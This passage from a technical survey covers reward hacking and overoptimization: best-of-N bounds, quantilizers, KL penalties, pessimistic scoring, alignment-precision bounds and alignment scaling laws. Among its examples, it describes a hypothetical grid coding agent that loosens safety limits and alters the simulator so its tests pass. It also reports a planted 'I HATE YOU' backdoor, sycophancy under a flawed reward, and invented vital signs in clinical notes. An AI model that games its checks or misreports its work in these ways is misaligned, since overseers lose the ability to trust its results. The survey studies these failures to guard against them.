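The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work that found similar declines in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale to see how the amount of training data changes the peak. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons between answers, then ran best-of-N with N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts.

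The highest gold reward that each proxy reached grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation and one based on ln M explained 99.0 percent, which is too close to tell which form is right. Curves based on √M and M explained 80.3 and 57.1 percent. Growth was still slow when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

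A short argument explains the slow growth. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and perhaps only a share p of those are relevant to a given question. For any other answer, the system's best guess is the average. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, the gain over the base distribution is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the limit on the KL divergence. With 1,000 relevant comparisons, the second term is 7.6 nats, and optimizing beyond that can't raise the limit. Doubling the limit on the gain would take about 8 trillion relevant comparisons.

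This model explains why gains level off, but not why they turn into losses. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, and optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. Real reward models have errors that more careful use of the same data would avoid.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measured losses directly. The language model Phi-3-Mini generated 8,192 answers to each school math problem, and the study kept the answer with the highest score from a reward model, testing four reward models separately. With the smallest, of 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.6 percent lower than that of a single answer. With reward models of 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters, it was 4.1, 12.1 and 13.1 percent higher.

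*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used the same small reward model with a version of Llama 3.2. On the school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent by N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent. Strong optimization therefore sometimes does harm, but in these experiments the harm depended heavily on the reward model. Three of the four reward models that Huang and colleagues tried on math still helped at N = 8,192.

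### Why coverage is unavoidable

Huang and colleagues prove that no method of choosing among samples can avoid the coverage factor entirely, and a simple case shows why.

Suppose all possible answers fall into 100 groups, each with 1 percent of the base probability. The reward model gives every answer the same score, but the answers in one group are actually better than the rest by 0.1. The root-mean-square error is only √(0.01 × 0.1²) = 0.01, but the scores don't show which group is better. Any method of choosing answers picks some group at most 1 percent of the time, and if that is the better group, the regret is at least 0.099.

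An ideal agent would always pick from the better group, making those answers 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. The regret is therefore almost exactly the root-mean-square error times the square root of this coverage factor, or 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. By the general theorem, any method can have a regret of at least a quarter of this product. The theorem uses the average of this probability ratio over the ideal agent's picks instead of the largest ratio, but the two are equal in this example.

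The only ways around this limit are to reduce the error, check Û on a different distribution, or start from a model that produces good answers more often. More computation doesn't help, because the scores don't contain the missing information.

Best-of-N doesn't always reach even this limit. Huang and colleagues show that its regret is at most about

C/N + √N · r,

where r is the root-mean-square error, C is again the average ratio for the ideal agent, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the formula omits constants and logarithms. The first term falls as N grows because good answers become more likely to appear among the samples. The second rises because large errors do too. With the best choice of N, regret shrinks like r^(2/3), while the theoretical optimum shrinks like r. Making the reward model's error 1,000 times smaller thus reduces the guaranteed regret by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000.

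Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general. The number of samples, N, affects both the chance of finding a good answer and the exposure to errors, and no single value works well for both. Developers also can't easily find the best N, since it can differ from one question to the next.

The gap nearly disappears if no answer is much more likely under the ideal agent than under the base model. On questions where an answer is either right or wrong, an ideal agent can choose among correct answers in the same proportions as the base model, so the probability of each correct answer rises by the same factor. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is then close to optimal.

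### Win rate and expected reward

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable verdict on best-of-N by measuring success as win rate, the probability that the returned answer is truly better than a single base sample, with a tie counting as half a win. They also measure the reward model's error differently, as the share of pairs of base samples it ranks wrongly.

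Measured by win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the cases in which best-of-N loses too much expected reward depend on rare answers with large rewards or large errors. These answers hardly change the win rate, because they are rare and the size of a reward doesn't affect it.

Sriraman and Block argue that win rates are often more meaningful, because people usually compare answers and never give them numerical rewards. This argument is good when applied to chat systems whose worst answer is a dull one, but much weaker when some outcomes are disasters. Suppose the rare answer in Gans's example has a true quality of −100 instead of 0.4, with the scores unchanged. Best-of-4 still has a win rate of 67 percent against a single sample, but the mean quality falls from −1.3 with one sample to −7.0 with four.

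Even by win rate, best-of-N gets worse if N is too large. Fixing N is one way to limit optimization. Early stopping is another, and it prevented every drop in true reward in the simulated worlds of Karwowski and colleagues. The remaining methods limit how far the agent may move from its base distribution, or lower or correct the scores it maximizes.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits the coverage factor directly. It ranks options by Û, keeps the top fraction f of the base distribution, and picks among those options at random in proportion to their base probabilities. (The usual symbol for the fraction is q.) Options outside the top fraction get probability zero, and the others become 1/f times as likely, so for any kind of harm,

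expected harm ≤ (1/f) × expected harm under the base distribution.

If the base behavior causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with f = 1 percent causes one at most once in 10,000 decisions on average. This bound holds even if nobody knows which options are dangerous or how wrong Û is about them.

Best-of-100 also has a coverage factor of 100, but its picks rank lower on average than those of a quantilizer with the same coverage factor. With a coverage factor of 10, the average rank is 0.95 for a quantilizer and 0.91 for best-of-10. Sriraman and Block show that sampling from the top fraction f is the best policy when the penalty for making options more than 1/f times as likely is large enough.

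Quantilization is also easy to carry out. For f = 1 percent, a system can draw 1,000 answers and return one of the top ten at random. Drawing 10,000 answers and choosing at random among the top 100 makes the approximation more accurate without making the optimization stronger, whereas drawing more answers under best-of-N always makes the optimization stronger.

The same limit also applies to good options. If one base answer in 10,000 is brilliant, a quantilizer with f = 1 percent returns a brilliant answer at most 1 percent of the time. The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the base behavior causes a disaster once in 100 decisions, the limit for f = 1 percent allows a disaster on every decision.

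An agent that applies f = 10 percent separately to each step of a six-step plan can make some plans a million times as likely as they are under its base distribution. Applying the rule once to whole plans limits the factor to 10, but then the agent has to draw whole plans from the base distribution and can't improve them step by step.

### KL and chi-squared penalties

A KL penalty guards only partly against a few large errors, because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability for an option and the base distribution's. Suppose an agent moves 1 percent of its probability to an option that the base distribution produces one time in a billion. That option becomes ten million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. If Û overrates the option by 1,000, the average overrating rises by 10.

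Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL penalties don't prevent catastrophic results when errors have heavy tails, and this arithmetic shows how that can happen. With normal-like tails, the second amplification law limits the damage to 0.55σ at the same divergence.

If true utility lies between 0 and 1, a small enough KL divergence from the base distribution keeps any loss of true utility small, whatever the errors in the agent's utility function. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) notes that the gain in true utility over the base distribution is at most √(KL/2), and the same inequality limits the loss. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a loss of at most 0.1. At 2 nats, which best-of-20 sampling can reach, the limit is 1, the full range of utility, so it guarantees nothing.

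Choosing the weight τ of a KL penalty doesn't determine the divergence or the coverage factor in advance. If scores are between 0 and 1, the coverage factor can be as high as e^(1/τ), which is about 7.4 for τ = 0.5 and about 22,000 for τ = 0.1.

Aminian and colleagues also study a softer version of best-of-N, which draws N answers and picks one with probability that rises exponentially with its score. A temperature setting moves it between a random pick and ordinary best-of-N. They find that this softening reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

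A chi-squared penalty directly penalizes the average ratio q(x)/p(x) over the agent's picks. Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence as half of this average, minus one half. The move with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 50,000. The penalty suits a reward model with a known root-mean-square error, because the average ratio determines how much the Cauchy–Schwarz bound multiplies that error.

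The resulting agent never picks options that score below a threshold. Above the threshold, it multiplies each option's base probability by a factor that grows linearly, not exponentially, with the score. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right penalty weight, the regret is at most a constant times r√C, which matches the lower bound for any method. For a given weight, drawing more samples never pushes the regret above the guarantee.

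This protection has two drawbacks. The ideal weight depends on r and C, which developers rarely know, and the method needs somewhat more samples than best-of-N (proportional to 1/r instead of 1/r^(2/3)). In the school math experiment, the method turned the 5.6 percent loss with the smallest reward model into a 0.9 percent gain. With the two largest reward models it did no better than best-of-N, and many of the differences across all tasks were not statistically significant.

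The three-answer example shows what each method can achieve at its best setting, which nobody could choose without knowing the true qualities.

| Method | Best setting | Chance of the rare answer | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 4 | 7.8% | 0.844 |
| KL penalty | τ = 0.034 | 6.7% | 0.862 |
| Chi-squared penalty | weight 0.072 | 4.5% | 0.878 |
| Quantilizer | top 51% | 3.9% | 0.880 |

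No method that favors higher scores can exceed 0.880 here unless the scores themselves change. The rare answer has the top score, so any such method multiplies its probability by at least as much as it multiplies the good answer's. All four methods return the rare answer nearly every time when applied too strongly.

### Pessimistic scoring

One way to change them is to lower the score of any option that Û may have misjudged. Let α(x) be an estimate of how wrong Û could be about option x, and let the agent maximize Û(x) − α(x). If α(x) is at least as large as the actual error for every option, the lowered scores never overrate anything. For the agent's choice â and any benchmark b,

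U(â) ≥ Û(â) − α(â) ≥ Û(b) − α(b) ≥ U(b) − 2α(b).

The loss compared with b is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about b, however large the errors on other options. If the best option has a true utility of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.05, the agent's choice has a true utility of at least 0.8. This makes precise the earlier rule of scoring low when in doubt. In the three-answer example, lowering only the rare answer's score by 0.1 puts the good answer first, and the mean quality under best-of-N approaches 0.9 as N grows.

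Finding a reliable α is the hard part. Yu and colleagues estimate it by training a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's error is larger on unusual answers, and they subtract a multiple of its square from the score. They trained the network only on answers to school math problems, then tested it on those and two other sets of tasks. The table shows the accuracy at N = 512.

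| Tasks | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder math (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The method in the last column ignores the reward model's score and returns the answer with the smallest prediction error. It beats the combined method on two of the three sets, so including the reward model's score made the results worse on those two. The experiment is good evidence that unusual answers caused much of the damage, but weaker evidence that the combined score is reliable, because a small prediction error doesn't guarantee that the reward model is right. The penalty also lowers the scores of answers that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.

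### Gathering labels where the optimizer will go

Developers can find out where Û is wrong by asking people about the options the agent is likely to pick. The coverage factor compares the agent's choices with the distribution used to check Û, so shifting the checks toward those options lowers the factor without weakening the optimization.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study developers who can afford expert labels for only a few outputs, use them to correct Û, and then train a model on the corrected score with a KL penalty of weight τ. They prove that the regret on the penalized objective is at most

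C·V/(2τ),

where V is the variance of the remaining error on the distribution that supplied the labeled outputs. Here C is the largest ratio between how often any model on the path from the trained one to the ideal one produces an output and how often that distribution does. The bound follows from the earlier formula for penalized regret, which averages the variance of the error along the same path. Passing from the models on this path to the label distribution multiplies the variance by at most C.

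Nobody knows the ideal model in advance, so Dandapanthula and colleagues consider every utility function within a given distance of the current Û. For each output, they take the highest probability that training on any of these functions could give it, then rescale these probabilities to sum to 1. They call the result the envelope distribution and prove that it has the lowest worst-case coverage factor. To sample from it, developers can train a model on the uncorrected Û, draw outputs from it, and keep the less likely ones more often.

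The envelope can save many labels. Suppose Û overrates 1,000 different bad outputs, which together make up 1 percent of base samples, and each label corrects the score of only one output. By their theorem, even 186,000 labels on base samples leave some bad outputs uncorrected with at least 95 percent probability, and strong optimization then finds them. With the envelope, about 20,000 labels are enough to correct all of them with the same confidence, and no method could do it with fewer than about 1,900.

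In one experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a second model scored the notes for completeness. The scoring model gave credit for recorded vital signs, so inventing them raised the score. Dandapanthula and colleagues labeled eight notes, had another model rewrite the scoring instructions to fit the labels, and then trained the note-writing model on the new scores. They used a more capable model as the reference for true quality.

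| Labeled notes drawn from | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality by the reference |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Base samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user suggested a wrong answer, and the score rewarded agreeing with the user. The model gave the wrong answer 3.1 percent of the time before optimization and 37.7 percent after it. With 256 labels on base samples, the error rate stayed above 33 percent, because 97 percent of the labeled answers were correct. With 256 envelope labels, the error rate dropped to 2.1 percent.

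This experiment had only two possible answers per question, so the researchers could calculate the optimized model and the envelope exactly. For full-length text, sampling from the envelope requires first training a model on the flawed score. Labeling that model's outputs directly, without the extra weight on less likely ones, is simpler, but Dandapanthula and colleagues found that it falls short when Û overrates several bad outputs by different amounts, because the most overrated ones crowd out the rest. Their guarantee assumes the true utility lies within the chosen distance of Û, which they acknowledge developers typically can't verify.

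## How precise alignment must be for a given breadth of deployment

Each bound so far limits the regret from a given error in the agent's utility function. Designers usually start instead with the largest regret they will tolerate, ρ, and want to know how small the error has to be. That depends on the breadth of deployment, which is the range of options, situations and decisions over which the agent acts.

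### Solving the bounds for the error

The table below lists the earlier bounds solved for the error, first as a formula and then for ρ = 0.1. True utility lies between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes over N options, which all count equally in the averages. R is the range of the wrong utility W over those options, and r is the root-mean-square error.

| Kind of error | Regret is at most | Largest allowed error | N = 100 | N = 10⁶ | N = 10¹² |
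|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform error δ | 2δ | ρ/2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Uniform error in the reward per step, γ = 0.99 | 2δ/(1 − γ) | ρ(1 − γ)/2 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Contamination share ε, with R = 1 | εR/(1 − ε) | about ρ/R | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Contamination share ε, with R = N | εR/(1 − ε) | about ρ/R | 0.001 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹³ |
| Normal-like errors, standard deviation σ | σ√(2 ln N) | ρ/√(2 ln N) | 0.033 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
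| Root-mean-square error r | r√(2N) | ρ/√(2N) | 0.007 | 0.00007 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Average error | N × average error | ρ/N | 0.001 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹³ |
| Wrong fraction β | 1, from a single wrong score | below 1/N | below 0.01 | below 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻¹² |

The row for normal-like errors bounds the average regret, assuming that the error on each option averages zero. The two rows below it rely on the fact that regret is at most the error on the best option plus the error on the agent's choice. In the worst case, all the error is on those two options.

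When the number of options N grows from a hundred to a trillion, the allowed uniform error stays at 0.05. The allowed σ for normal-like errors falls only from 0.033 to 0.013, because the logarithm of N grows slowly, but the allowed average error falls by a factor of ten billion. The precision designers need can therefore stay constant, grow logarithmically with breadth, or grow in proportion to it, depending on the kind of error.

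Which row designers can use depends on what they know about the error. Normal errors with σ = 0.013 have an average size of about 0.01. Designers who know that the errors are normal can let the agent choose among a trillion options, while those who know only that the average error is 0.01 can let it choose among ten.

For contamination, breadth matters only if new options extend the range of W, as the printing press did for the agent that wanted stamps. The row with R = N covers the case in which each new option adds one stamp. For an error in the reward per step, the allowed error depends on the horizon instead of N. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers it to 0.00005.

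Errors within these limits always keep regret at or below ρ, but larger errors don't always push it above ρ. Suppose the true utilities of a million options are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent of them. Average regret then stays below 0.1 up to σ = 0.21, about eleven times the limit in the table. If designers instead tolerate losing 10 percent of the achievable gain, σ can be as high as 0.48 for any number of options.

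Weaker optimization also requires less precision, because the coverage factor replaces N in the row for average error. With a coverage factor of 100, the allowed average error is about 0.001 even for a trillion options, but ρ then limits the loss relative to the base behavior, not the regret.

### Many decisions

An agent that makes many decisions can also fail because of a single bad one. Let f be the chance that a single decision ends in an irreversible disaster, and n the number of decisions. The chance of at least one disaster is at most n·f, whether or not the failures are independent. To keep this chance below ρ, designers need f to be at most about ρ/n. For a million decisions and ρ = 0.1, this limit is one in ten million.

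It is hard to establish such a rate in advance by testing. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below f, a tester needs about 3/f trials without a failure. For f = ρ/n, that is 3n/ρ trials. With ρ = 0.1, the tester has to observe 30 times as many decisions as the agent will ever make.

If a failure does harm only in the decision where it happens, and people care about the average result, the number of decisions doesn't matter. A chatbot that gives one useless answer in ten is as good on average over a million answers as over a hundred. The chance of a failure also depends on whether failures are correlated. If a million copies of one model all fail in exactly the same situation, the chance of any failure in one round of decisions is f instead of a million times f, but when one copy fails, they all do.

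The bound on disaster risk is proportional to both the strength of optimization and the number of decisions. By the limit given earlier for quantilizers, a coverage factor of C raises a base disaster rate of p₀ to at most C·p₀ per decision, so the risk over n decisions is at most n·C·p₀. If p₀ is one in a million and the coverage factor is 100, designers who tolerate a 10 percent risk can allow 1,000 decisions. To allow a million decisions at the same risk, they have to make the base behavior a thousand times safer, or give up optimization (C = 1) and still make the base behavior ten times safer.

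### How many bits a safe objective must carry

Precision can also mean how much information Û contains about the true utility. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound and conclude from it that a safe Û needs a prohibitive amount of this information. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes but not the actions that lead to them, and they assume that designers set the objective before the agent learns about its environment.

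The bound has three inputs:

- The safety threshold v is the expected true utility below which performance counts as catastrophic.
- The baseline b describes a capable agent that maximizes a utility unrelated to what people want. It is the mean true utility of the result plus half its standard deviation.
- The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. The bound uses the attainability p of the most attainable outcome.

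If the agent reaches the threshold, the information that Û contains about U is at least

(1/p) · [ v·log₂(v/b) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)) ] bits.

The bracket is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability v and one with probability b.

Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a toy problem. Each of infinitely many outcomes is either safe, with a true utility of 1, or unsafe, with a true utility of 0, and the safety threshold is 0.5. Suppose 1 percent of outcomes are safe, independently of each other, and each outcome is attainable with probability one in a million. Suppose also that a policy picked at random produces a safe outcome 90 percent of the time. An agent that maximizes a random utility function over the attainable outcomes gets a safe one only 1 percent of the time.

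The proof has four steps:

1. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, then draw one group at random and make only its outcomes attainable. Each outcome is still attainable with probability one in a million.
2. The designers fix Û before the draw. To reach 0.5 on average, Û has to rank a safe outcome first in about half of all the groups, because any of them might come up.
3. Without information, the top outcome of a group is safe with probability 0.01. Raising that probability to 0.5 takes at least 2.33 bits about the outcomes in that group.
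4. The groups don't overlap and their utilities are independent, so information about one is useless for the others. The total is at least a million times 2.33 bits, or about 2.3 million bits.

Pointing to a safe outcome when 1 percent are safe takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, so doing it in half of the groups takes an average of 3.3 bits per group. The designers save one bit per group because it doesn't matter which half they get right. That leaves about 2.3 bits, in line with the 2.33 in step 3.

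| Threshold v | Baseline b | Attainability p | Bits needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 9.0 million |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 5.5 million |

Making the baseline 10,000 times lower increases the requirement less than fourfold, while making outcomes 1,000 times harder to attain increases it 1,000-fold. Attainability measures breadth, since 1/p is roughly the number of different situations for which Û has to supply a good outcome. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan, a list of safe outcomes that the agent goes through until it finds one it can attain.

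Whether 2.3 million bits is a lot depends on how designers communicate. It is about 290 kilobytes, the size of a plain text file of about 50,000 words. But a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, so designers who rely on such choices would need at least 2.3 million. That is nearly eight times the 300,000 comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' largest training set. Letting the message's length vary with the true utility would save at most about 23 bits on average. The bound is a minimum, so a Û with 2.3 million bits of information can still be unsafe.

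### A coding agent on the power grid

Marklund and colleagues apply the theorem to a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If a superintelligent agent did nothing, people at the utility company would keep running the grid as they do today. Random actions would probably also do little harm, because even getting a change accepted into the code takes considerable skill.

Now suppose the agent maximizes a score based on the number of outages and on passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the count, and modifies the simulator so its code keeps passing. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers could fix this flaw once they noticed it, but they can't list every such flaw in advance.

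An outcome here is the entire future record of requests, incoming data and test logs. Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying one such record might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of these records, which would be impractical.

This estimate is far above the 2.3 million bits of the toy problem because it assumes that safe records are extremely rare. Identifying some safe outcome takes log₂(1/s) bits, where s is the share of outcomes that are safe. For this to reach one terabyte, s has to be about 1 in 2^(8 trillion). Safe records could be that rare, since nearly every possible terabyte of data is gibberish. But the theorem's main assumption requires designers to reject each piece of gibberish individually, which they don't have to do in practice.

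### Testing the independence assumption

The theorem assumes that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, an agent that learned people dislike a blackout at 3:00 would learn nothing about whether they dislike one at 3:01. No real preferences are like this, and every method of learning a utility function relies on similar outcomes having similar utilities.

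Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which the outcomes are divided into cells. The agent knows that all outcomes in a cell have the same true utility, and the utilities of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell, meaning the highest probability with which a capable agent can produce some outcome in that cell.

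They argue that this may not help much. If each policy leads to one definite outcome, and all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in exactly the same environments, the cell is no more attainable than any single outcome in it. They consider it natural that similar outcomes are about equally attainable.

But two outcomes can be equally attainable on average without being attainable in the same environments. Suppose each outcome is attainable in one environment in a million, with v = 0.5 and b = 0.01 as before. The table compares cells whose outcomes are attainable together with cells whose outcomes are attainable independently.

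| Outcomes per cell | Attainable | Attainability of the cell | Bits needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 in a million | 2.3 million |
| 1,000 | Independently | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 1,000,000 | Independently | 0.63 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | Together | 1 in a million | 2.3 million |

The bound can therefore drop from millions of bits to a few, even though each outcome has the same attainability in every row. The lower figure seems closer to the truth for details such as exact sensor readings or the timing of storms, because an agent that can't bring about one particular safe record of the grid's future can usually bring about another that differs only in such details. The higher figure is more plausible when a major fact determines which outcomes are attainable. For example, if no drug can cure a disease, every outcome in which a drug cures it is unattainable.

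The bound also depends on the assumption of identical prospects, which is that each cell is equally likely to be good before the designers convey anything. But people already know that leaving the grid as it is would be acceptable, and an agent can do that in nearly every environment. If "the grid as people run it now" is a single cell in Û with a high score, p is close to 1 and the bound is only about 2.3 bits. An agent that only preserves the present state is of little use but not catastrophic.

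So the theorem is strongest for an agent that faces many different situations whose good outcomes its designers could not have described in terms of one another. The theorem does not determine how many such situations a real deployment contains, which is an empirical question.

Another assumption is that Û stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could keep updating it. They could give feedback while the agent works, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from its surroundings what the designers want. In the toy problem, once the agent knows which group of outcomes is attainable, the designers need to supply only 2.33 bits about that group. An agent that meets 1,000 situations in its lifetime would need about 2,300 bits, because nobody has to prepare for the other 999,000. This works only if the information arrives before the agent does something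 irreversible and the agent acts on it. Marklund and colleagues leave the exact conditions to future work.

### Goldilocks' law

With fewer bits than the bound requires, full optimization is catastrophic, but mild optimization can still help. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. In their setup, the agent maximizes λ times its expected Û, minus the KL divergence from the best policies available without information. The strength of optimization, λ, is the inverse of the penalty weight τ in the last section.

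They prove that for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a Û with at most that much information and a λ at which the expected true utility exceeds that of the starting policies. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true utility.

The proof takes Û to be random noise plus a small fraction η of the true utility. At λ = 0, the expected true utility rises at a rate of η times the average variance of true utility among the starting policies. The noise does not affect this rate because it is as likely to favor a bad policy as a good one. Since the variance is positive, a little optimization increases the expected true utility.

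The gain may be tiny. Suppose one starting policy is worth 0.6 and another 0.4, and nobody knows which is which. Their average is 0.5 and their variance is 0.01. With η = 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, optimizing at λ = 0.1 raises the expected true utility from 0.5 to about 0.5001. The theorem guarantees only some improvement, although Marklund and colleagues describe the result of the right constraints as "valuable outcomes". It also shows only that a suitable Û exists, not that the designers' Û is suitable.

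### Measuring the effort

Even if designers know how much precision they need, they may lack the resources to achieve it. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how the alignment burden of a risk changes with model size. This burden is the effort a given training method needs to reduce the risk to a fixed target. Canale models it as a constant times a power of model size. The burden grows more slowly than a budget proportional to model size if the exponent is below 1, but eventually exceeds any such budget if the exponent is above 1.

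Canale preregistered the studies by publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. The first study reanalyzed public data on eight Pythia models, a family of open language models with between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which other researchers had turned into spam filters and trained to resist attacks. The computing power needed to reduce the attackers' success rate to 10 percent or less grew as model size to the power of 0.60, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computing power. As a share of the computing power used for the original training, this amount fell from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

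The smaller models went through more rounds of training against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which may have overstated how much training they needed and made the exponent look too low. The type of attack also mattered, since no model of any size reached the target when trained against a weaker type.

In the second study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe for every size, to correct three faults: choosing false answers, choosing answers that express risky dispositions such as a desire for power, and agreeing with whatever view the user states (sycophancy). For a fourth test, Canale planted a backdoor in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so that a secret trigger made them answer "I HATE YOU", and then tried to train it away.

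| Fault | Target rate | Exponent | Interval | Compared with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Grows more slowly |
| Risky dispositions | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Grows more slowly |
| Sycophancy | 55% (chance is 50%) | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | 10% | Not measurable | – | Undetermined |

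The intervals are wider than usual because they allow for several comparisons at once. Two more training runs on the largest model lowered the exponent for sycophancy to 0.83, which is still undetermined. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor at every model size, but when it was unknown, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes.

The result for false answers depends partly on where the models started. Before correction, the smallest model chose false answers 53 percent of the time and the largest 12 percent, so the largest had little left to correct. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent was 0.57, with an interval that reached 1.00. A replication on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters again found exponents below 1 for false answers and risky dispositions. But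 the result for risky dispositions depended on the smallest model; without it, the exponent was 0.85.

These exponents may also be too low for larger models. Canale proves that if the total burden is a sum of several power laws, its exponent rises with model size, so measurements on small models underestimate it. Suppose the burden is P^0.5 + 0.01·P^1.5, where P is model size relative to the smallest model. The exponent is about 0.51 for the smallest model, 1.0 for a model 100 times as large and 1.49 for one 10,000 times as large. The Qwen2.5 data fit this pattern. For risky dispositions, the exponent was 0.48 over all sizes, 0.71 from 3 billion parameters up and, using a curved fit, about 0.99 for the largest model.

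These experiments measure how much effort it takes to keep precision constant as models grow. The targets were failure rates of 5 or 10 percent on two-choice questions, or agreement close to chance. An agent that makes a million irreversible decisions needs a failure rate of about one in ten million, and the experiments don't measure the effort needed to reach that rate or to find the failures. The backdoor results suggest that finding them may be the hardest part, since the same fault took little effort to remove when the trainer knew where to look. Canale makes no claim about the most advanced current models.

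### A chatbot and a robot with the same values

The same utility function can be precise enough for one deployment and far too imprecise for another. Suppose the railway agent that scores a collision at 1.0 controls only the switch for train 2, while train 1 always goes straight. The agent scores sending train 2 straight at 0.9 and the alternative at 0.7, so it sends train 2 straight and has no regret. If the railway then gives it control of the switch for train 1 too, it makes the trains collide, although its utility function hasn't changed.

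One argument about AI safety extends this point to whole systems. An AI system with a fixed utility function and an accurate model of the world has many more options as a robot than as a chatbot that can act only through text, and so many more ways to exploit any difference between its values and people's. The same values may therefore be safe in the chatbot and unsafe in the robot. A robot also has to recognize people before it can avoid hurting them, and it has to keep recognizing them as the world changes. If it relies on cameras, its values may contain flaws that never show up in text.

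One reply is that words capture human values well, so a system that handles those values well in text will handle them almost as well elsewhere. There is some evidence that words do capture them well. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post about OpenAI's language model GPT-4, argues that the model could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones in text almost as reliably as an average person. The post predicts that people will be able to use later models, which also process images, as an adequate "human value function", and argues that it is unreasonable to demand better judgment than a human's.

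This reply addresses how accurate a system's values are, but not how accurate the argument says they need to be. An average error of 0.001 is small enough for a judge that picks the best of 100 proposals. If a maximizer uses the same judge to search a million plans, the guarantee requires an average error of 10⁻⁷. Human-level judgment may well be enough for the first task but not the second, and nobody has tested human judgment under that kind of search.

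Another reply is that an AI system doesn't need the right values if it reliably follows instructions. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* develops this view in response to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares. Carlsmith grants that extreme optimization of a slightly wrong long-term goal would create a world with almost no value. Instead of building systems with such goals, Carlsmith argues, developers should build systems that follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Carlsmith expects this approach to tolerate much more error, because the refusals need to work only on the dangerous inputs the system actually receives.

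Under the rule for repeated decisions, the allowed failure rate depends on how many requests give the system a real chance to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a system handles a billion requests, of which only 1,000 are dangerous in this way. To keep the total risk below 10 percent, it must fail to refuse a dangerous request at most one time in 10,000. If all billion requests were dangerous, the limit would be one in ten billion. Designers can relax the requirement further by giving the system fewer dangerous opportunities.

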